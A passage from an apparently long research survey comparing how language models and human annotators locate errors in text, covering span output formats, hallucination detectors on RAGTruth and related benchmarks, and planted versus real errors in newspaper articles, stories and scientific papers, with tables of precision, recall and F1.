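| Generated texts, other models | 19 | 11 | 24 | 0 |
| Propaganda, reasoning models | 28 | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| Propaganda, other models | 27 | 11 | 15 | 1 |

Over both tasks, 61 of the reasoning models' 108 marks were correct (56%), compared with 46 of the other models' 108 (43%). The whole advantage came from the generated texts, where only two of the reasoning models' 54 marks were plainly incorrect, compared with 24 of the other models' marks. On propaganda the two groups were nearly equal, although individual models differed widely, with o3-mini correct on 15 of its 18 marks and DeepSeek on six.

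The researchers checked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks on generated texts in the same way and found 45% correct. On that task, 48% of the six models' marks were correct overall, so on average the models erred about as often as the skilled crowdworkers, but the figure was 61% for reasoning models and 35% for the others. These samples are small, especially for single models, and the check covers only what an annotator marked, so it doesn't measure how many errors the crowdworkers or models missed.

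Some of the models' mistakes were matters of convention, such as marking a rounded number as misleading. Others were misreadings, as when a model wrote that the data had no wind speeds when it did. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage but wrote in its explanation that the passage agreed with the data.

### Moderate agreement with similar error rates

A model can be as accurate as a crowdworker and still agree poorly with them, because the two miss different errors and seldom make the same false alarms. For example, if each independently finds five of a text's ten errors and also makes five wrong marks, they will agree with an F1 of only about 0.25. The models' scores on the generated texts, from 0.18 to 0.33, are near this value.

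The manual check supports this explanation. In the earlier version of the paper, the model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with the human marks by only 51%, and by 24% when the category also had to match, so a large share of what the models marked correctly was scored as wrong.

About half of the models' marks and about half of the crowdworkers' marks were not fully correct, so anyone who wanted a reliable list of errors would have to check each mark.

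Models make the first pass much cheaper. The researchers earlier estimated that marking 1,000 generated texts would cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

### Three ways to return a passage

A model can judge a passage correctly and still fail to identify its exact words to the software. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, by three researchers at Charles University, compares three output formats: giving the passage's character positions, quoting it, and copying the whole text with tags around the passage.

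A summary might contain the sentence "The trial began in 2019 and ended in 2019" when the trial ended in 2021. A model correctly identifies the second date as wrong and quotes "2019". If the software takes the first match, it marks the correct start date instead of the wrong end date. The model's correct judgment then counts as both a false alarm and a miss, so its precision and recall are zero.

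Character positions would avoid this ambiguity, but models count characters badly because they process text as tokens. For example, Almaghout and colleagues found mismatches in at least 80% of positions. That figure includes positions that were off by a single character, so it does not show how far the models typically missed. The prompt asked for the position of a passage's last character, whereas many programming languages use the position just after it, and a model that mixed up these conventions would have failed every time.

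Quotations can also fail when a model tidies the text. One test sentence had spaces around the hyphens in two French place names, "Saint - Gaudens" and "Haute - Garonne". Llama 3.3 70B identified both places but quoted them without the spaces, so the software could not find either. Missing text leaves no words to quote, so the researchers had the model quote the word before the gap.

A tag shows exactly which occurrence of a phrase the model is marking, but the model has to copy all the text without changes. Models tend to correct typos, capitalization and even false statements as they copy. This is especially a problem when searching for defects, because the model may correct the words it is supposed to mark.

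### How much the format matters

The researchers tested the formats on finding names of people, organisations and places, grammatical errors in learners' essays, and translation errors from the same WMT collection. They also made an artificial task in which the model had to find some occurrences of a repeated pattern and ignore others. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1, with matching categories.

| Output format | Names | Grammatical errors | Translation errors | Repeated patterns |
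|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags in a copy of the text | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Character positions | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Positions, with numbers inserted in the text | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Quotation | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Quotation with occurrence number | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Models did badly when they gave plain positions, but putting a position number before each word more than doubled their score for names. When models quoted the text, asking which occurrence they meant (the first "2019" or the second) greatly improved their scores on the repeated patterns but made little difference for names, which seldom recur in these short texts. Tags worked best for grammatical errors, perhaps because a model can tag just one wrong ending but tends to quote a longer phrase.

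Reasoning can make up for poor counting. Qwen3-8B's score for names with plain positions rose from 0.19 to 0.70 when the researchers switched reasoning on, but the model sometimes listed the characters one by one and ran out of output space before it answered.

For translation errors, every format except plain positions scored between 0.11 and 0.12. A better format can't help much when the model and the annotators select different passages.

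### Forcing an exact copy

The researchers also propose LogitMatch, which prevents a model from misquoting. A model writes by scoring every possible next token and choosing among those with high scores. LogitMatch changes this process only inside quotations. The first token of a quotation must occur in the original text, and each later token must continue the same passage or close the quotation.

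With Qwen3-8B, LogitMatch raised F1 for grammatical errors from 0.12 to 0.17, still below tagging's 0.27. Scores for names and translation errors fell by less than a point out of 100. The method guarantees that the quoted words exist in the text, but if they appear more than once, it can't determine which occurrence the model's quote refers to.

In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) applied the same idea to tags. Their software allows the model only to insert a tag or continue the original text. They tested six models on six collections of text. Without the constraint, 34.6% of the tagged copies differed from the original, and they gave those copies no credit for any marks. With the constraint, only 0.022% of 255,312 outputs failed, because the model ran out of space or never finished reasoning.

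This strictness explains part of the difference from the Charles University results, in which unconstrained tagging looked dependable. The software in that study searched for the closest matching passage when a copy contained small changes. Unconstrained tagging of grammatical errors by Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, scored 0.53 there and 0.36 in Štulc and Drchal's study, though the prompts also differed.

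Both methods need access to the scores for each possible token, which ordinary chat services do not provide, so quoting is still common. A prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a study of translation errors, requires the model to copy the faulty words exactly instead of giving their positions. Štulc and Drchal also tested quotations that included a few neighbouring words to show which occurrence was meant. The software could not find 8.5% of these quotations in the original text, rising to 22.4% for long legal passages.

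Requiring the models to copy text exactly did little to improve their choice of passages. On translation errors, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.140 with the constraint and 0.139 without it. Constrained tagging missed the least of the three methods Štulc and Drchal compared, but it usually marked more passages than quoting did, and more of them were wrong. The models also labelled 72% of the minor translation errors as major, which a copying constraint cannot correct.

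## Statements the source does not support

A model that summarises an article or answers a question from web pages may add something its source doesn't mention. Readers can check such a statement against the source, so they agree much more about which texts contain unsupported statements than about which texts are slop. They agree less about where the unsupported passage begins and ends, and the human annotators of one widely used dataset missed some of these passages.

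### What annotators mark

That collection comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 texts in which six models answered everyday questions from web passages, described restaurants and bars from structured records and reviews, or summarised news. One source gave weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures. The model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32, and the annotators marked that phrase.

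The annotators also marked statements that might be true but had no support in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also counted it as an error when the model treated a blank field in a record as "no". Niu and colleagues separated evident errors, such as a wrong number, from subtle ones, such as an inferred detail or a word with different implications.

Two annotators labeled each text independently and agreed on 91.8% of whole texts and 78.8% of spans. In the final labels, 43.1% of texts contain an unsupported statement. If both annotators flagged texts at that rate, their kappa would be about 0.83. The copy-editors' kappa in the slop study never exceeded 0.11 across all their texts. The agreement on spans depends on how the researchers matched them, so it is not comparable with an F1.

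### Nine test sets from six collections

Huang and Lane's *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines RAGTruth and five other human-marked collections in one format, with 6,461 test examples. The six tasks are answering questions with a supplied source, answering them without one, describing structured data, writing biographies, summarising and translating. Three collections (FAVABench, HalluEntity and Mu-SHROOM) came without a fixed source, so Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve one. A judge could therefore assess a statement correctly against the retrieved source and still disagree with annotators who had used other evidence.

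The table compares GPT-5-mini, prompted and with reasoning enabled, to three detectors trained for the task. One detector is Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training texts. LettuceDetect, a much smaller model by Kovács and Recski (2025), was trained on the same texts. PsiloQA was trained on answers in which GPT-4o had marked the errors. The scores are token-level F1.

| Test set | Share of words marked by people | GPT-5-mini | Llama 2, RAGTruth | LettuceDetect | PsiloQA |
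|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth answers | 4.1% | 0.603 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.072 |
| RAGTruth data descriptions | 4.0% | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.089 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 3.0% | 0.541 | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.053 |
| FaithBench summaries | 15.4% | 0.387 | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.225 |
| Zhou summaries | 46.6% | 0.514 | 0.357 | 0.559 | 0.547 |
| Zhou translations | 13.6% | 0.435 | 0.398 | 0.382 | 0.216 |
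| Mu-SHROOM answers | 32.6% | 0.642 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.556 |
| FAVABench answers | 14.2% | 0.260 | 0.327 | 0.242 | 0.210 |
| HalluEntity biographies | 22.7% | 0.525 | 0.354 | 0.198 | 0.363 |

Llama 2 averaged 0.518 over the six tasks, and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.498. Llama 2's lead comes from RAGTruth, which supplies all the texts for two tasks and a quarter of the summaries. GPT-5-mini did better on five of the six test sets from other collections. Its scores also varied the least across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.19 for Llama 2.

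No judge in the table exceeded an F1 of 0.39 at finding the faulty words in FaithBench, which was hard partly by design. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), FaithBench's creators chose articles whose summaries existing detectors disagreed about. The same paper reports that o3-mini could still tell sound summaries from unsound ones with a balanced accuracy of 84% (the average of its accuracy on each kind).

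### How a detector inherits its error rate

A detector trained on marked texts learns how often to expect an error as well as what errors look like. Suppose a phrase has features that are five times as common in unsupported phrases as in supported ones. If 4% of the training text was unsupported, the probability that this phrase is unsupported is

5 × 0.04 / (5 × 0.04 + 0.96) ≈ 0.17

If 47% of the training text was unsupported, the probability is

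5 × 0.47 / (5 × 0.47 + 0.53) ≈ 0.82

LettuceDetect marks tokens whose probability exceeds 0.5. It would mark the phrase after training on the second kind of text, but not after training on the first.

Huang and Lane compared how much text the detectors marked and found that detectors marked more when errors were more common in their training data. RAGTruth's training summaries contain few errors, and the Llama model trained on them marked little in any summary, even in the Zhou collection, where 91% of summaries contain an error. Errors appear in 96% of PsiloQA's training examples, and the detector trained on them marked something in almost every text.

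A detector can also learn to recognise the kind of text in which errors are common. In RAGTruth, 68.6% of the data descriptions contain an error, compared with 29.1% of the answers. A detector that flagged every data description would be correct about two-thirds of the time without checking any facts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns about such shortcuts in RAGTruth.

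### The score for marking nothing

The highest figures in the table are less impressive than they look. Huang and Lane compute F1 for each text and average the scores, and a clean text that the judge leaves unmarked evidently scores 1. Recall figures in Dong, Bai and colleagues' *SOPO* (2026) are consistent with 160 of the 900 answers in RAGTruth's test set being flawed. A detector that marked nothing would therefore score about 0.82 on the RAGTruth answers, well above GPT-5-mini's 0.603 and just below LettuceDetect's 0.833. It would score about 0.77 on the RAGTruth summaries, higher than LettuceDetect.

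The same arithmetic shows that GPT-5-mini lost points by marking text in answers that the annotators considered clean. Its score of 0.603 means that it did this in about 27% to 48% of those answers. The lower figure assumes that it scored zero on every flawed answer, and the higher figure assumes that it marked every flawed answer perfectly.

Dong and colleagues counted characters over the whole RAGTruth test set, a method under which marking nothing earns no credit:

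| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.328 | 0.677 | 0.442 |
| GPT-5 | 0.307 | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| o3 | 0.438 | 0.632 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.649 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.633 |

The trained detectors still do better on the kind of text they were trained on. SOPO is a small Qwen model that Dong and colleagues trained on RAGTruth, using a larger model to generate guiding questions about its mistakes without revealing the answer. The general-purpose models found more of the unsupported text than either detector, but annotators had accepted more than half of the text these models marked. GPT-5 did no better than the smaller version of the model. Both scored much higher than GPT-4-turbo, which had an F1 of 0.283 in Niu and colleagues' original test, though that test used a different prompt. All the general-purpose judges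 in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well score higher.

### What reasoning changes

Huang and Lane ran three model families with and without reasoning. For OLMo, they compared a version trained to reason with one that was not.

| Model | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 |
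| OLMo-3-7B | 0.383 | 0.425 |

Reasoning reduced opposite faults in the two smaller models. Qwen without reasoning marked something in most clean texts and scored 0.13 on them. Reasoning raised that score to 0.67, meaning Qwen left about two-thirds of the clean texts unmarked. OLMo without reasoning rarely marked anything. On texts with errors, reasoning raised OLMo's F1 from 0.28 to 0.39.

GPT-5-mini improved on all six tasks. It improved most on descriptions of structured data, where its F1 rose from 0.321 to 0.528. Its precision nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.51, while recall rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. The Charles University researchers likewise found that training in reasoning helped most when a judge had to compare a text with data.

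Huang and Lane's results include exceptions to their claim that reasoning helped every model on every task. Qwen's F1 fell slightly on biographies and translations. OLMo's fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on answers with a supplied source, probably because most of those answers contain nothing to mark, so a judge that starts marking more will raise more false alarms. The scoring method does not fully explain the average gain, though. In Dong and colleagues' test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning had an F1 of 0.265, and the reasoning version of the same size had 0.448.

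An automatic search for better prompts barely changed GPT-5-mini's average. It improved results on summaries but worsened them on questions without a supplied source, perhaps because the search had only five examples per test set to learn from.

### Where a mark begins and ends

Huang and Lane conclude that much of the lost F1 comes from disagreement about boundaries. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 reference spans (74.9%), but overlap is a lenient standard, since a judge that marked all the text would reach 100%. The differences in length were also large. When GPT-5-mini marked too much, its spans averaged 23 words longer than the annotator's, and when it marked too little, they averaged 31 words shorter.

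People also disagree about where an unsupported passage begins and ends. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) studied 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, each marked by about 11 people. They compared each person's marks with the passages that most of the others had chosen. Character-level F1 was 0.653, but it was 0.288 when the spans had to match exactly. In 22.3% of the pairs that differed, one person's marks lay entirely inside the other's. For example, one annotator might mark a wrong date and another the whole clause around it.

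GPT-5-mini's 0.642 on Mu-SHROOM is thus about what another person would score. The comparison is rough because one score is calculated over tokens and the other over characters. The reference labels are probably similar, since under the contest rules described in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a passage gets a firm label only if more than half the annotators mark it.

Scoring by sentence removes most of the boundary problem and raises GPT-5-mini's average to 0.691, the best of all the methods. Some of that rise is easy to get, because the Zhou summaries average 20 words and nearly all contain an error, so a judge can do well by flagging every sentence. PsiloQA, which marks almost everything, had the highest sentence-level score on them, at 0.906.

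Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that gives full credit to any mark inside a reference span. It would stop penalising a judge that marks only an incorrect date when the annotator marked the whole clause containing it. But a mark one character long would also get full credit, so they recommend using the measure only alongside measures of overlap.

### The spans GPT-5-mini missed

GPT-5-mini marked no part of the other 2,524 reference spans. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, sort them into five categories.

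| Category | Share of missed spans | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | The source supports the marked words, or they are a stray fragment |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | A single example becomes a general rule |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | A restaurant is "casual", though the record leaves its ambience blank |
| Misattribution | 7% | A fact about one person or place moves to another |
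| Subjective language | 3% | A "cozy" or "friendly" place, with no basis in the source |

GPT-5-mini missed 25% of the reference spans if every human label was sound, but only about 9% if GPT-5.4 sorted the misses correctly. The true figure is probably somewhere between, but no person checked the sorting, and GPT-5.4 was judging another OpenAI model. The labelling-error category was also broad enough to include acceptable paraphrases and "modest" inferences, whereas RAGTruth's annotators had instructions to mark inferred details. GPT-5.4 may therefore have counted labels as errors when the annotators had followed their guidelines. Huang and Lane treat the proportions as approximate.

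Most of the remaining errors differ only slightly from the source. The judge has to notice that "some" has become "most", or that a plausible adjective has no basis in the source, and comparing names and numbers won't reveal either. Niu and colleagues found in 2024 that every detector they tested caught a larger share of evident errors than of subtle ones.

### Errors the annotators missed

RAGTruth's annotators also left many unsupported statements unmarked. When other researchers annotated 408 of its test texts again for a collection called RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. The increase probably reflects a stricter standard or the splitting of long passages, as well as oversights. But it shows that the original annotators' high agreement does not mean they found everything, because two people who miss the same statement count as agreeing.

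In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the work to nearly the whole test set and found 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported content. A language model picked out the 1,546 texts where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed them. This review would miss any errors that both the model and the first annotators had missed, but a check of 70 texts that the model had not picked out found over 98% of them correct.

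The new labels change how good a detector looks:

| Labels used to score LettuceDetect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original RAGTruth | 0.649 | 0.540 |
| Yu and colleagues' revision | 0.727 | 0.294 |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers and summaries) | 0.912 | 0.135 |

When scored against the fuller labels, LettuceDetect has higher precision than it did on the original labels, but it misses far more errors. It was trained on labels from annotators who marked errors sparingly. GPT-5's true precision is probably also higher than its low score on the original labels, since some of its apparent false alarms may be errors that the annotators overlooked.

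### Checking one claim at a time

Yu and colleagues' own detector splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against short stretches of the source, then against the whole source. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it reached a span F1 of 0.404 on RAGTruth++, compared with 0.081 for a single direct prompt. The direct prompt was almost as good at deciding whether an answer contained any error, with an F1 of 0.727 against the detector's 0.776. GPT-4o mini was evidently much better at detecting that an answer contained an error than at locating it, though part of the gap may come from quotations that the software failed to match.

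A judge's task is easier when it is given the sentence to check. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. It is hard to tell from these rates how many unfaithful sentences the judges caught, because most of the sentences may have been faithful.

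People also make mistakes on this task. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators sorted sentences into four categories by how the source supported or contradicted them. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and labels that two annotators agreed on were right 89% of the time.

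## Errors with a known answer in articles, stories and papers

RAGTruth's annotators had to find the unsupported statements themselves, and later checks showed that they had missed many. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error in a text, or by collecting texts whose publishers or authors later admitted a mistake. Either way, they know where at least one error is, but the text may contain others, so these tests measure recall better than precision.

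### Corrections in a newspaper

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), researchers at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, used both planted and real errors in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. They read 234 corrections that Nikkei had printed between 2020 and 2023. About half (121) concerned a wrong word, such as Washington State instead of Oregon, and 79 concerned a wrong number, date or unit. One common type, which rarely occurs in AI-written text, happens when a writer types a Japanese name by its sound and the software converts it into the wrong characters with the same pronunciation.

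The researchers imitated the common types of error by swapping words or numbers in 1,100 texts from Nikkei articles, and left 100 other texts unchanged. The models had six worked examples but no access to outside sources. One version of the task was to copy out each sentence that contained an error, and the other was to put tags around the wrong words.

| Judge | Precision, sentences | Recall, sentences | Precision, words | Recall, words |
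|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B, fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-8B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-8B, fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

When GPT-5.4 tagged wrong words, nearly four-fifths of its tags were correct, but it missed about three-fifths of the wrong words. When it listed faulty sentences, more than half of the sentences it listed had no fault, even though a faulty sentence should be easier to pick out than a wrong word. Asking a model to list faulty sentences may push it to find some, much as GPT-5 found bias in nearly every article when asked only about bias.

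GPT-5.4 did best on errors that contradicted the surrounding text. It did much worse on errors that required outside knowledge to detect, which made up most of the planted errors. Wrong units and misplaced digits were easier to find because they often produce absurd values, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams.

The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 on 147 real errors from the corrections, all of which a simple word swap could fix. Its word-level F1 fell from 0.52 on the planted errors to 0.17, and its sentence-level F1 from 0.44 to 0.11. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the real errors were more complex and depended more on background knowledge. The real errors had also got past a reporter and the newspaper's editors, who would have caught the most obvious ones, whereas nobody had screened the planted errors.

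### Plot holes in short stories

A plot hole contradicts something else in the story, so a reader can usually find it without outside knowledge. For *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) planted plot holes in fairy tales, myths and other old stories. A model picked a fact from the first act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and about 70% passed.

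The main test has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. A second test has 97 flawed and 103 unaltered stories, averaging 2,703 words. The judge had to decide whether a story contained a contradiction and, if so, quote the sentences involved. It got credit for the location if it quoted at least one sentence from the answer key. Nine undergraduates studying English did the same task on 50 of the shorter stories, with three answers per story.

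In the table, the last column and the 48% for people are approximate, because they are worked out from other published scores.

| Judge | Stories | Flawed stories flagged | Error located | Clean stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Short | 64% | 48% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short | 83% | 64% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Long | 77% | 33% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | Short | 87% | 72% | 41% |
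| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | Long | 81% | 46% | 71% |
| o1, medium reasoning | Short | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| o1, medium reasoning | Long | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Short | 57% | 25% | 31% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Long | 84% | 6% | 92% |

On short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the people each pointed to the wrong place in about a quarter of the flawed stories they flagged. On long stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed to the wrong place more than half the time. o3-mini seems to have recognised most of the long flawed stories, but it flagged even more of the clean ones and located almost none of the errors. If the test had measured only how many flawed stories were flagged, o3-mini would have looked like the best judge of long stories.

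Length is probably not the only reason for the drop. The long stories are all fairy tales, and the lead researcher alone checked about two-thirds of them. Scores also fell with length within the short set, but the correlation was weak (between −0.1 and −0.2 for most models). The students did not read the long stories, so we don't know how much people's scores would have fallen.

The students' mistakes mostly came from overlooking details, while the models often reported contradictions that weren't there. For example, they treated a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale as an inconsistency. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet but made little difference to o1.

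### How many passages a judge may return

Research papers are much longer than these stories, and a reviewer has time to follow up only a limited number of a model's suggestions. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured how the number of suggestions affects the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each inserted errors into machine learning papers, with each error meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. The researchers discarded any error that a fresh copy of the same model found. After this and other filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. The final test has 713 papers with one planted error each.

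Five models read the papers as PDFs and returned up to ten passages, most serious first. Each passage had a length limit so that a model couldn't succeed by quoting whole pages. A model got credit for finding an error if one of its passages matched a passage in the answer key. It didn't have to explain what was wrong, so it could get credit for choosing the right passage for the wrong reason.

| Judge | Found in first passage | In first three | In first six | In up to ten | Median passages returned |
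|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5's top ten passages included more than four times as many of the planted errors as its first choice alone, so its ranking was a poor guide to where the errors were. Much of its lead over Gemini came from returning more passages. With three passages from each model, GPT-5 found 19.2% of the errors and Gemini found 15.7%.

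GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper. If each success came from a single passage, only about one passage in 22 pointed to the planted error. This ratio shows how much a reviewer would have to read, but it doesn't measure precision, because some of the other passages may have pointed to real faults in the original paper.

### Errors that authors admitted

The SPOT benchmark, from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), contains 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors that the researchers made themselves and acknowledged. Of these, 59 led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. The papers average about 13,000 tokens and 18 images. A model counted as finding an error only if it gave the error's location and described the same problem as the answer key.

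OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so it reported about 15 unlisted problems for every listed error it found. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 10.1%, and none of the other eight models exceeded 6%. Running o3 four times raised the share of errors found at least once from 18% to 38%. In four runs, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, whereas GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated figures.

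A model can correctly judge that a paper is flawed without finding the actual error. One mathematics paper was withdrawn by its authors because of a gap in the arguments for two theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect.

Newer systems do much better on the proof errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested systems on 29 SPOT errors from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single prompt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and examines each one at length, found 89.7%.

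The researchers compare these results with SPOT's original best score of 21.1%, but that score covers every kind of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 always missed. Their grader also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and they describe SPOT's grader as stricter. The improvement since 2025 is therefore probably smaller than it appears.

Running a model more often is an inefficient way to raise recall. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. Ten runs would produce about 100 problems to check. If the runs were independent, the chance of finding the error would be only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

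### Newer models on planted errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, all published after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from typos and small misquotations to an abstract that contradicted the paper. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table gives the percentage of errors found.

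| Judge | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

These models are newer than those in the *FLAWS* test, but the errors they were given were also easier, because nobody had removed the ones a model could find. The prompt also made a large difference. With the short prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 2% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers, but it found more than half of SPOT's proof errors when Jayaram and colleagues asked it for a detailed error report. A model that writes a general review may leave out errors it would have reported if asked to look for them.

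In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) counted an error as found only if the model quoted the altered passage and explained the problem correctly. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% with OpenAIReview, a program that has the model read one passage at a time and keep a running summary of definitions and claims. Recall rose from 67% to 83% for false claims and from 67% to 85% for errors in experiments, but only from 46% to 47% for small changes to equations.

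This pattern suggests that reading in parts helps when a judge has to connect distant passages. OpenAIReview may also find more errors because it makes more comments. Two other systems, which are limited to about five to ten comments per paper, found only 21% and 27% of the errors.

Errors made by deleting text were the hardest to detect in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). The study put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by removing it. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the tested systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, including one that removed the statement about whether the researchers had reported all their measures.

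### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors can be too easy to find. Litvak began deleting text because the models found the first set of planted errors so readily that the test could not distinguish between the models. Models also write most planted errors, and they may write the kinds that other models notice. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five ambiguous.

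An inserted error may also stand out because it reads badly. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 conference papers. People who read a sample of 50 said 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A judge could flag such a passage for its awkward join without noticing the contradiction. Models were also less likely to find a contradiction the further it was from a paper's main claims, so recall depends partly on where researchers insert the errors.

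Xi and colleagues' filter has the opposite effect, because it keeps mainly the errors that a strong model missed. Recall on planted errors can therefore be higher or lower than recall on natural ones. The Nikkei study gives the most direct comparison, since it tested the same model on both kinds of error from the same newspaper. The planted errors were much easier to find.

### Whether models remember the answer

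A model may have read a correction or retraction notice during training, but this probably explains few of the successes with real errors. GPT-5.4 did badly on Nikkei's corrections even though they were several years old. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 well-known retracted articles without letting them search the web. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models said the article had not been retracted.

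Those were open-weight models, and a model could have memorized a corrected fact without memorizing the retraction. Web access creates a more direct risk. Google's Paper Assistant Tool searches the web before writing its final report and could in principle find a withdrawal notice.

A model might find a planted error because it remembers the original text and notices the change. This could have happened with Ahuja and colleagues' stories, which are old and freely available online, though the low scores suggest that remembering them did not help much. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided the problem by using papers too new for any of their models to have seen in training.

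### False alarms that were real errors

An answer key lists only known errors. Ahuja and colleagues asked people to check the plot holes that models had reported in unaltered stories. Most readers accepted eight of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 reports and four of o3-mini's 17, but only two of GPT-4o-mini's 54. The researchers removed the stories with accepted reports before calculating the final scores.

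Experts checked the models' reports on a few papers and found only one real error that was not on SPOT's list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Son and colleagues then treated the list as complete, but a few papers are too small a sample to support that assumption for all 83. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of cancer research papers, models missed most of the contradictions that a human evaluator had found, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also found some that the evaluator had missed.

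Zubeldia and colleagues had other models and software check the objections that reviewing systems raised to unaltered papers, instead of counting every one as false. For most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. These figures leave out ambiguous cases and objections that the reviewing model made with little confidence, so a person checking every comment would probably find more that were wrong or not worth acting on.

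## Judgments of whole texts

When a model gives a whole text a single score, the score doesn't show which passages it was based on. As with translations, the model can give the right score but be wrong about which passages are bad. Many systems use only this overall score. Their models can agree with people about most texts and still accept many of the bad ones. They also often rate machine-written prose above human prose, even when experts prefer the human version.

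### Rare failures in summaries

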